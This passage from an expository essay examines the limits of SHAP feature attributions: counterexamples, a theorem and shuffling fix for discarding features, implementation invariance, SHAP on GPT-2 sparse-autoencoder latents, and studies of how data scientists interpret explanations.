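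Some of the most extreme cases also depend on treating class labels as quantities. *Explainability is Not a Game* identifies this as one of two causes, the other being that SHAP counts every coalition. In the honours student example, SHAP could explain whether the model returns 1 instead of the number it returns. That depends only on honours status, so honours status gets 0.5 and the other features get zero, which matches the features' relevance. The same change fixes the four-value example but not the switch example, because the switch's outputs are already 0 and 1.

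The critics' own papers record some of the wider dispute. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that readers look at the public reviews. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent papers that defend SHAP as effective and say it has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP to be reassessed. The defence does not answer the counterexamples, because a method can be useful in many applications and still give misleading zeros in others. However, the counterexamples do not show that any particular published finding is wrong.

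### A different game with the same formula

Despite the titles of their earlier papers, the critics propose keeping Shapley's formula and redefining the scores (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game*). In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a coalition is worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. At (1, 1) in the four-value example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the switch model, the three features get 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the switch no longer gets zero.

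This repair loses much of what people use SHAP for. The new scores always add up to 1, so they do not show how far the prediction is from the average or in which direction a feature moved it. They can also be equal for features with very different effects. For the linear model $3x_1+x_2$ at (1, 0), neither feature alone guarantees the exact prediction of 3, so each gets a score of one half, although one coefficient is three times the other. If predictions within 1 of each other count as the same, $x_1$ alone is enough and gets a score of 1. For models that predict quantities, the scores therefore depend on a tolerance that someone has to choose.

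Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with those of the shap package on 11 datasets. They measured how similar the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top three features. The average similarity ranged from 0.00, for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, to 0.84, for a decision tree that classifies irises. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation seems too strong for the two decision trees tested, which averaged about 0.7 and 0.84. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better, because the new scores meet the critics' standard by construction.

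### Zero everywhere in the data

In the four-value example, the global chart still shows that $x_1$ matters, with an importance of 0.5. It matters in practice whether a global chart can miss such a feature altogether, because people use these charts to decide which features to drop. Robi Bhattacharjee, Karolin Frohnapfel and Ulrike von Luxburg examine this practice in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* and list ten recent scientific studies that rely on mean absolute SHAP values. One identified the 20 most important of 48 biological measurements for estimating a person's physiological age, and another chose 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants for closer study. They note that scientists are mostly careful, using the ranking to choose features for further analysis without deleting the rest.

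By their definition, one can discard a feature if every pair of inputs in the data that differ only in that feature gets the same prediction. They show that marginal SHAP can give a feature a value of zero at every input in the data even if the feature fails this test.

In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model's output clearly varies with $x_1$ around the ring, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero at every point on it. Marginal SHAP combines the $x_1$ of one point with the $x_2$ of another, and many of these combinations land in the hole of the ring or in the corners outside it. No data lie there, so the researchers could choose the model's outputs freely, and they chose outputs that make the contributions of $x_1$ cancel everywhere on the ring.

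A linear program, a standard technique for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, found suitable outputs. The technique applies because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The constraints require the SHAP value of $x_1$ to be zero wherever there are data, and the program maximises the difference between two outputs that share the same $x_2$. It also found smaller cases, including one on a grid of nine cells with data in only four.

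Three equally common rows of data are enough for an example that readers can check by hand. The values in these rows can also be combined into three other inputs that do not occur in the data.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In the data? | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 5 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
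| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | −1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In the data, the prediction always equals $x_1$, yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero in all three rows and the whole attribution goes to $x_2$. For the first row, the mean prediction is 1. If $x_1=0$ is fixed first, marginal SHAP averages the outputs 0, 0 and 5, because two of the three rows have $x_2=0$ and one has $x_2=1$. This raises the expected prediction to 1.67, so $x_1$ contributes +0.67. If $x_2=0$ is fixed first, the expected prediction is the average of 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67, and fixing $x_1$ then lowers it to 0, a contribution of −0.67. The two contributions average to zero.

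The local and global explanations agree that $x_1$ has no importance. A team that dropped $x_1$ for this reason would keep only $x_2$, which has the same value in the first two rows even though the model's predictions for those rows differ. Conditional SHAP would instead assign a global importance of 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0.33 to $x_2$.

The outputs in the ring and three-row examples were chosen to give a feature the model uses a SHAP value of zero, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But researchers have deliberately built biased models for which SHAP hides the bias.

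### Why the missing combinations matter

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations of individually occurring feature values. In the three-row example, it consists of all six rows of the table, including the three off-support inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature there.

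With two features, the proof is short. Let $a(x_1)$ be the expected prediction when only $x_1$ is known, $b(x_2)$ the expected prediction when only $x_2$ is known, and $m$ the mean prediction. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero exactly when

$$f(x_1,x_2)=b(x_2)+m-a(x_1)$$

Suppose this equation holds for every combination. Averaging both sides over the values of $x_2$ turns the left side into $a(x_1)$, so

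$$a(x_1)=\mathbb{E}[b(X_2)]+m-a(x_1)$$

Therefore $a(x_1)$ is the same number for every $x_1$. The right side of the first equation then depends only on $x_2$, so the output cannot depend on $x_1$. The averaging step requires the first equation to hold for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, including those that never occur. In the three-row example, it holds only for the combinations in the data, so $x_1$ can have a SHAP value of zero even though the model uses it.

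For more features, the proof starts by writing the SHAP value as one weighted average of expected predictions minus another. The first average covers coalitions that include the feature. The second covers coalitions without it, so it cannot depend on the feature's value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on the feature's value either. The difficult step is to show that the model itself then cannot depend on the feature. The proof does this using Lie algebras, mathematical structures that describe how much the order of operations matters.

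If every combination of values occurs in the data, the extended support is no larger than the data. All four inputs occur in the four-value example, so the theorem explains why $x_1$ could not have zero importance overall there.

Since real SHAP values are seldom exactly zero, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It applies to models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Both the inputs to explain and the reference data must come from the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own frequencies but is independent of the others. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is then at most $\varepsilon$, there is a function $g$ that does not use the feature and stays close to the model:

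$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the extended distribution and $d$ is the number of features. Always predicting 0.5 keeps the mean squared difference to 0.25 or less, so the bound is useful only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is well below 0.25. Because $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $d^2$, the importance would have to be less than 0.0025 with 10 features, and less than 0.00004 with the 79 features of the mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues trained. The bound covers the worst case, so a feature with a larger value may still be harmless to drop.

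### Shuffling the columns first

The theorem leads to a simple repair, which requires no change to the SHAP software:

1. Shuffle each column of the dataset separately, so that every feature keeps its values but loses its connection with the others.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using it both for the inputs to explain and for the reference data.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature as usual.

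Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the bound then applies directly to the numbers KernelSHAP returns, with an added error term for the limited sample. The bound holds even if those numbers are poor estimates of the true SHAP values, so a team does not have to establish their accuracy first.

In a large dataset that repeats the three rows from the example, shuffling would raise the global importance of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.44, which would keep a team from dropping it. But $x_2$ would still rank first, at 0.74, even though the prediction equals $x_1$ in all the real data. Shuffling makes it safer to discard features with very low scores, but the rest of the ranking can still be wrong.

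The main drawback of shuffling is that it also tests the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose two features are always equal, and a model returns $x_1-x_2$. The output is then 0 for every real input, so discarding either feature would not change any real prediction. After shuffling, the features often differ, and both look important. A hospital could keep collecting a measurement only because it would change the model's output for patients who cannot exist.

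The opposite mistake is also possible with the approximate guarantee, because it limits the average error over the shuffled inputs, not the real ones. If a dataset has ten identical yes-or-no columns, only two of the 1,024 possible combinations are real, and they make up about 0.2 percent of the shuffled inputs. The model's output could therefore change completely for every real case while the mean squared difference is only 0.002. The exact theorem avoids this problem because it covers each combination individually.

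Shuffling also removes the agreement between local and global explanations. The rows of the shuffled table do not describe real applicants or patients, so the global chart no longer averages the explanations that real people received.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend their method as a first choice for removing features, and they note that better ones exist. A team can test directly whether a feature is needed for realistic inputs by training a second model without it to reproduce the first model's predictions. If the second model succeeds on new data, the feature is not needed to reproduce the first model's predictions for such inputs. In the three-row example, a second model with only $x_2$ would fail, because it would have to return both 0 and 1 when $x_2$ is 0.

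## Whether SHAP values describe what happens inside a model

Even if SHAP values described a model's input-output function perfectly, they would not show which internal computation the model uses, because different computations can produce the same function.

### The argument from identical functions

The argument has five steps:

1. For a given input and reference distribution, marginal SHAP calculates every coalition's value from the model's outputs alone.
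2. Two models with the same input-output function return the same output for every completed input.
3. Every coalition therefore has the same value in both models, and every feature has the same SHAP value.
4. The two models may still reach their outputs by different steps.
5. The SHAP values therefore cannot reveal which steps a model takes.

Computing more SHAP values does not distinguish the two models, because they have the same values at every input and therefore the same bar charts and dependence plots. Local explanations agree with global ones to the same degree in both models, whatever the models do internally.

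Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with two small neural networks. Both use ReLU, a standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The network $f$ subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU, and $g$ subtracts it before. Their intermediate results differ whenever $x_1$ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then turns both outputs into 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the coalitions at the input (3, 1) have these values:

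| Known features | Completed input | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1=3$ | (3, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2=1$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| both | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In both networks, $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −0.5, but intervening inside the networks reveals a difference. The inner ReLU for $x_1$ returns 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. Doubling that value raises the network's output from 1 to 4 in $f$, but only from 1 to 3 in $g$.

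Sundararajan and colleagues propose as an axiom that an attribution method should give the same values for networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. Their reason is that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and this definition does not mention the implementation. Training might settle on either of two sets of weights for the same function, and they think the explanation should not depend on which. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about the model's architecture. The axiom therefore deliberately excludes the information needed to explain the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

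A method can break the axiom and still describe the computation poorly. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through a network step by step. In $f$, the number entering the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit at that step and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, that number rises from 0 to 1 and the output also rises by 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ more credit in $g$, although doubling the inner number has a larger effect in $f$.

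SHAP values still give some information about the computation, despite the argument from identical functions. If a feature's exact marginal SHAP value is non-zero, the output depends on that feature, so the model must use it somewhere. The value does not show where the model uses the feature or what it combines the feature with, so Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for auditing and debugging, not for explaining mechanisms. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, also distinguish a feature's importance from the mechanism that produces the answer.

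Whether the missing information matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Barez and colleagues warn that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. If the models agree only on the test data, marginal SHAP may still distinguish them, because it also runs them on off-support inputs, as it did with the duplicated features. If they agree on every possible input, neither will predict better than the other, but the difference still matters to someone who wants to edit the model, train it further or monitor its internal activity.

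### Two trees with one function and different explanations

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which the shap package runs when the user supplies no background data, is an exception to step 1. Its value function depends on the order of the tests in each tree and on the number of training cases that went down each branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom and colleagues, 2023) shows that this version can therefore rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

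Their example has two features between −1 and 1. Each cell of the table gives the prediction and the share of cases:

| | $x_1$ negative | $x_1$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ negative | 2.03 (33%) | 2.03 (1%) |
| $x_2$ positive | 1 (27%) | 2 (39%) |

One tree tests $x_2$ first and tests $x_1$ only if $x_2$ is positive. The other tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ on both branches. The mean prediction is 1.74, so for the 27 percent of cases with a prediction of 1, SHAP has to divide a difference of −0.74. Filom and colleagues' figures give these values:

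| Method and tree | SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in those cases | Global SHAP importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | −0.490, −0.250 | 0.33, 0.26 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | −0.287, −0.453 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395, −0.345 | 0.34, 0.32 |

In these cases, each tree's path-dependent local ranking matches its global ranking. But the two trees rank the features in opposite orders, even though they make the same prediction for every input.

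The difference comes from how each tree fills in an unknown feature. Suppose only $x_2$ is known, and it is positive. The tree that tests $x_2$ first follows the positive branch and averages over the training cases there, where predictions of 1 and 2 occur in a ratio of 27 to 39. The expected prediction is 1.59. The tree that tests $x_1$ first averages over both branches of that test, weighted by all training cases. Since 60 percent of them have a negative $x_1$, its expected prediction is 1.4. Path-dependent TreeSHAP behaves like conditional SHAP for some coalitions and like marginal SHAP for others, depending on the order of the tests.

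Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees are almost equally good by the usual criteria for choosing a first test. Training could plausibly produce either one, and a slightly different sample of cases could reverse the ranking without changing the function.

These values depend on the tree's structure, but a reader can't work out the structure from them. In both of these trees, the feature tested second gets the larger value when the prediction is 1. In the earlier tree with two bits that nearly always agree, the feature tested first got almost all the credit. A feature with a large path-dependent value could therefore have been tested first or second.

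### Applying SHAP to internal units

Researchers can also apply SHAP inside a model. They choose a layer and treat its activations (the numbers it passes on) as the features and the later layers as the model. The value function keeps the known activations at their actual values, fills in the others with activations recorded on reference inputs, and runs the later layers. Barez and colleagues note that attribution at several layers can help trace how information develops through a network.

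The argument from identical functions still applies, but now to the part of the network after the chosen layer. SHAP values for activations do not show how the earlier layers produced those activations or what steps the later layers take. They can even be the same for $f$ and $g$. At the input (3, 1), the inner ReLUs return 3 and 1 in $f$ and 2 and 1 in $g$. If both ReLUs return 0 in the reference, their SHAP values are again 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

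Mixing activations from different inputs can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, the internal equivalent of an off-support input. Choosing which units to assign SHAP values to is also difficult. If the units are individual neurons, their SHAP values would be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are a common way to find more interpretable units. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 entries. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network with two parts. Its encoder turns the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few entries that are not. In the standard version,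 training minimises

$$\|h-D(z)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,\qquad z=E(h)$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder and $z$ is the long list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises large entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Each entry of $z$ is a latent feature, which is active when it is above zero. Researchers usually work out what a latent feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, one might be active on words of praise.

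Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 percent of latent features may almost never activate in a poorly tuned autoencoder, and that several may represent the same concept. Some may also play no causal role in the language model, so a correct SHAP value for a latent feature does not establish that the language model uses that feature.

### A test with GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder with 32,768 latent features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each film review was labelled positive or negative, and they recorded the latent features at its last token.

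They then trained two probes, which are classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. A linear probe used all the latent features and classified 76.1 percent of the validation reviews correctly. A probe with one hidden layer of 32 units classified 73.5 percent correctly. It used only the 116 latent features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 percent of the validation reviews.

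Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP values for each probe's log-odds on 2,000 reviews, using another 100 reviews as reference data. Their global score for each latent feature is the average of its signed SHAP values, whereas global SHAP importance is usually the average of the absolute values.

To measure what the latent features do in GPT-2, they changed one feature at a time, either by ablation, which sets it to zero, or by steering, which adds a fixed amount to it. They measured how each change affected GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", then compared these effects with the attribution scores in two ways. The importance correlation ranks the scores and the effects by size, ignoring sign, and compares the two rankings. The directional correlation keeps the signs.

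Steering all 116 latent features at the last token gave these results for SHAP:

| Probe | Importance correlation | Directional correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Both importance correlations were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but weak. A correlation of 0.279 means the SHAP ranking accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the ranking of effects. Neither directional correlation was significant.

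The attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects. For the neural-network probe, the study compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the slope at the input by the input's distance from a baseline. Their correlations with each other ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. For the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly because their formulas all reduce to a weight times a distance from the mean. The methods explain the same output and compare it with the same reference data, so they can agree closely without correctly describing what happens inside GPT-2.

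The weak importance correlations also depended on the design of the test. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token instead of only the last, the correlation for the neural-network probe fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant. They also repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 latent features, and none of the individual correlations was significant after correction. But a test with only 20 features can easily miss a moderate correlation.

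### Local and averaged values inside the model

In the ablation test on 100 reviews, averaged SHAP values predicted the size of the effects better than local ones for the neural-network probe. They also did better for the linear probe, with an importance correlation of 0.285 against 0.202, but that gap could be due to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which latent features matter consistently.

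Local values still predicted direction better than averaged values for both probes. This result is less secure than it looks because the same list of averaged values was used for all 100 reviews. If the signs in that list were wrong by chance, the same errors would recur across the reviews, and a test that treats the reviews as independent would not detect this. For the neural-network probe, the averaged values had a directional correlation of −0.438, which is further from zero than the local values' 0.094, so reversing the averaged signs would have predicted direction in these reviews better than local SHAP did.

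Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attribution scores on their edited sentences, 100 with an emotional word deleted and 100 with a clause such as "it was wonderful" added. They measured the probability that a latent feature whose activation had changed gets a higher score than one whose activation had not, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

| Scores | Added clause | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|
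| Local SHAP values | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Averaged SHAP values | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP recovered the additions fairly well but did little better than guessing for the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latent features, leaving each change too small to detect. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

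The position of the edits may also explain part of the difference. The added clause always came at the end of the sentence, where the study recorded the latent features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. An added clause also changes more than the sentiment.

Another possible reason is that SHAP compares each feature with its average. Most latent features are inactive in most sentences, so when a deletion switches one off, its activation is close to average and SHAP gives it a value near zero. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the averaged SHAP values do not depend on the edited sentence and did no better.

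### A probe in place of the language model

The study's main limitation is that its SHAP values explain the probes, while its interventions measure GPT-2. A probe learns whatever helps it classify reviews, but the later layers of GPT-2 may use the same latent features differently or not at all. Sawant and Krejčí make the general point that finding information in a layer with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

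For the linear probe, the SHAP values are exact for the chosen reference data, so calculation error can't explain their weak correlation with the effects in GPT-2. They could describe the probe perfectly and still be a poor description of the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately compared the probe's SHAP values with effects in GPT-2, because researchers who attribute importance to latent features usually want to learn about the language model. Their result is good evidence against using a probe's SHAP values for that purpose without further checks, but it does not test whether SHAP is faithful to the model it explains.

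A more direct test would use SHAP to explain GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". To compute the value function, researchers would set some latent features to reference values, decode the result and run the remaining layers. They could then compare the SHAP values with the effects of ablation and steering on the same preference. This would require many runs of the language model for each sentence, whereas the SHAP values for the linear probe came from a simple formula.

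The study also covers only one layer, one autoencoder and one task, in a 124-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Xie and Al-Moubayed set the steering strength using a different output from the one they evaluated, which may have added noise. The correlations could be stronger or weaker in larger models or on other tasks.

Even a strong correlation would identify only which latent features influence the output. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering is evidence that a latent feature causally influences the output but does not explain how, because adding to one feature can affect several others or change the output by an unintended route. To describe the computation, researchers would also have to learn how the latent features at one layer produce those at the next, and test those connections with further interventions.

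## How people come to treat agreement as evidence

There is only indirect evidence on whether people mistake agreement between local and global explanations for faithfulness. Several studies document related errors, such as trusting charts without understanding them, but none of these studies compared people who saw matching local and global explanations with people who did not. The idea that the match itself persuades people is therefore still a supposition.

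### What data scientists noticed and missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find faults. They planted problems in US census data on income, trained models on it, and gave one model each to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five explored their model with SHAP, and the other six had a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves. Both tools offered local explanations, plots for single features and a global ranking of features.

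| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 that may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

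On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One participant treated agreement as confirmation. After comparing group averages in the data, this SHAP user wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and then gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the false ages were in both the data used for the test and the data used to train the model, so agreement between the test and SHAP could not expose the fault. This is a single case, and the agreement was between SHAP and a statistical test, not between a local and a global explanation.

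Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners with the same data and tools. About half saw local and global explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least influential features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not differ significantly from the others in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

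Counting users of the two tools together, only 5.6 percent of respondents accurately described what the score axis measured in the local explanation, and 1.9 percent did so for the global one. Someone who doesn't know what either axis means can still see that the same feature tops both charts, and could find the match persuasive.

Respondents with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, likewise found that experts were cautious, while novices were curious. It also found that experts value efficiency. This may discourage checking, since the developers in the study by Okeson and colleagues objected to extra charts mainly for the time they took.

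### Choosing between methods that disagree

Most practitioners do see explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed on the top features, their order or their signs. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

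One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the second, the bankruptcy counted against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although the model and its prediction were the same.

In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also given interviews, compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants. Krishna and colleagues had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they relied on KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for a method that multiplies each input by the model's slope. They gave three main kinds of reason:

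| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% |

Some of the theoretical reasons were sound. For example, one participant distrusted slopes because they describe the model only very close to the input. But none of the three reasons involves testing the explanation against the model, and fitting intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible.

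Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of participants resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them, but that percentage refers only to the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach.

A slope and a SHAP value can differ and both be correct, so settling on one method does not always hide a real conflict. For such cases, Sarpong and Commey propose first confirming that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and reference points and measuring the approximation error of each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

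Choosing a method because it is popular skips all of this. Suppose the lender in the bankruptcy example drops the second method and builds its global chart from the first as well. The local and global explanations will then agree, and a reviewer will see no conflict. But the reviewer will know no more than before about how the model treats bankruptcy. Running the model on this applicant once with the bankruptcy and once without it would show how the bankruptcy affects the prediction.

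Using several methods and looking for a consensus is not a reliable alternative. In the GPT-2 experiment, attribution methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. Developers can also produce consensus deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This changes the model and may make it easier to explain, but a team that has trained a model for agreement can't cite that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

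### Eight versions of Shapley values in front of analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of value function matters to the people who use the explanations. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, judging card fraud, credit risk (in two datasets), risk in pregnancy and income.

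For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. In most cases they also saw an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences derived from those values. The other cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers varied the version of Shapley values at random and didn't tell participants which one they saw.

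The table shows five of the eight versions. The numbers are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation.

| Version | Source of the unknown features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | Each feature drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | All drawn together from the data | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
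| Conditional | Rows similar to the case | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Filtered conditional | Rows with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Zero baseline | Zero for every feature | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it ignores every link between the unknown features and so can create even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP.

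No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the joint-marginal version runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Neither clarity nor benchmark performance was associated with measurably better decisions. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the filtered conditional version had the best insertion score, but participants found these two the least clear of all eight. In an analysis of individual cases, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

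Several versions did raise confidence. The largest increases came from conditional SHAP, a baseline of average values, and a version that compares the case with altered cases that get a different prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. The warning is reasonable, but direct evidence of automation bias would have to show that explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

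The two versions also differed in how accurately they were approximated. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. These networks found the correct top feature 82 percent of the time for the joint-marginal version but only 63 percent for the conditional one. Some of the differences in people's reactions may therefore come from approximation error.

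### A claim about averages in a proposal for bank capital

Banks have to hold capital against possible losses, and regulators expect them to explain how they calculated the amount. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, proposes SHAP for this purpose. The calculation has three steps:

1. A scenario, such as a war in West Asia, imposes losses on seven stock indices.
2. A machine-learning model called a Gaussian process turns each index's losses into an expected return and a volatility.
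3. A formula combines these 14 numbers into an estimate of the bank's loss under stress, which determines the capital.

Vadrevu's compliance proposal applies SHAP to individual results of the formula in step 3, but recommends averages for routine reports. It cites Lundberg and colleagues as having shown that local values can be "aggregated into global importance measures while preserving their axiomatic properties". Lundberg and colleagues had written of retaining local faithfulness, so the proposal changes their claim.

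Global SHAP importance does not preserve all the Shapley axioms. In the model $3x_1+x_2$ with two coin flips, the importances are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, but the predictions differ from their mean by only 1.5 on average. The importances therefore don't add up to the quantity they are supposed to divide. Additivity also fails, because the models $x_1$ and $-x_1$ each give $x_1$ an importance of 0.5, but their sum is always zero and gives it none. A feature that adds nothing to any coalition at any input still gets zero importance, and features with equal shares at every input still get equal importance.

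Vadrevu also takes the consistency axiom to mean that "a higher-shock input cannot produce a lower contribution to capital". But the axiom compares two models at the same input, not two inputs to the same model. If a formula reduced the capital as a shock grew, the SHAP value would fall as well, and the axiom would still hold. An auditor who accepted Vadrevu's reading would think SHAP guarantees something that only the formula can.

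As evidence of fidelity, Vadrevu checks whether the indices with the deepest losses make the largest contributions, and reports that they do in all three scenarios. But in the war scenario, the eurozone index is the main driver of the result, even though it falls by 40 percent and Hong Kong's index falls by 45 percent. There may be a good reason for this, such as the size of the bank's holdings, but it does not match the stated expectation. Even a perfect match would not establish faithfulness, because if the Gaussian processes had distorted the scenario, a faithful explanation of the result should fail this check.

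An auditor with the formula and the reference inputs could confirm that the 14 contributions add up to the difference between the stressed result and the baseline, and could see how Shapley's rule divides that difference between expected returns and volatilities. Vadrevu stresses that the contributions leave no unexplained remainder, but splitting the difference into 14 equal shares would also leave none.

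The auditor could not learn from these values how the Gaussian processes produced the 14 numbers, or whether the numbers are sound, even though Vadrevu presents SHAP as the answer to the opacity of those models. The auditor also could not learn how much capital a change in the portfolio would save. The paper advises banks to reduce positions rather than rely on hedging volatility when expected returns account for more than 80 percent of the result. Recalculating the capital with a smaller position would test that advice directly.

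### From the model to the world

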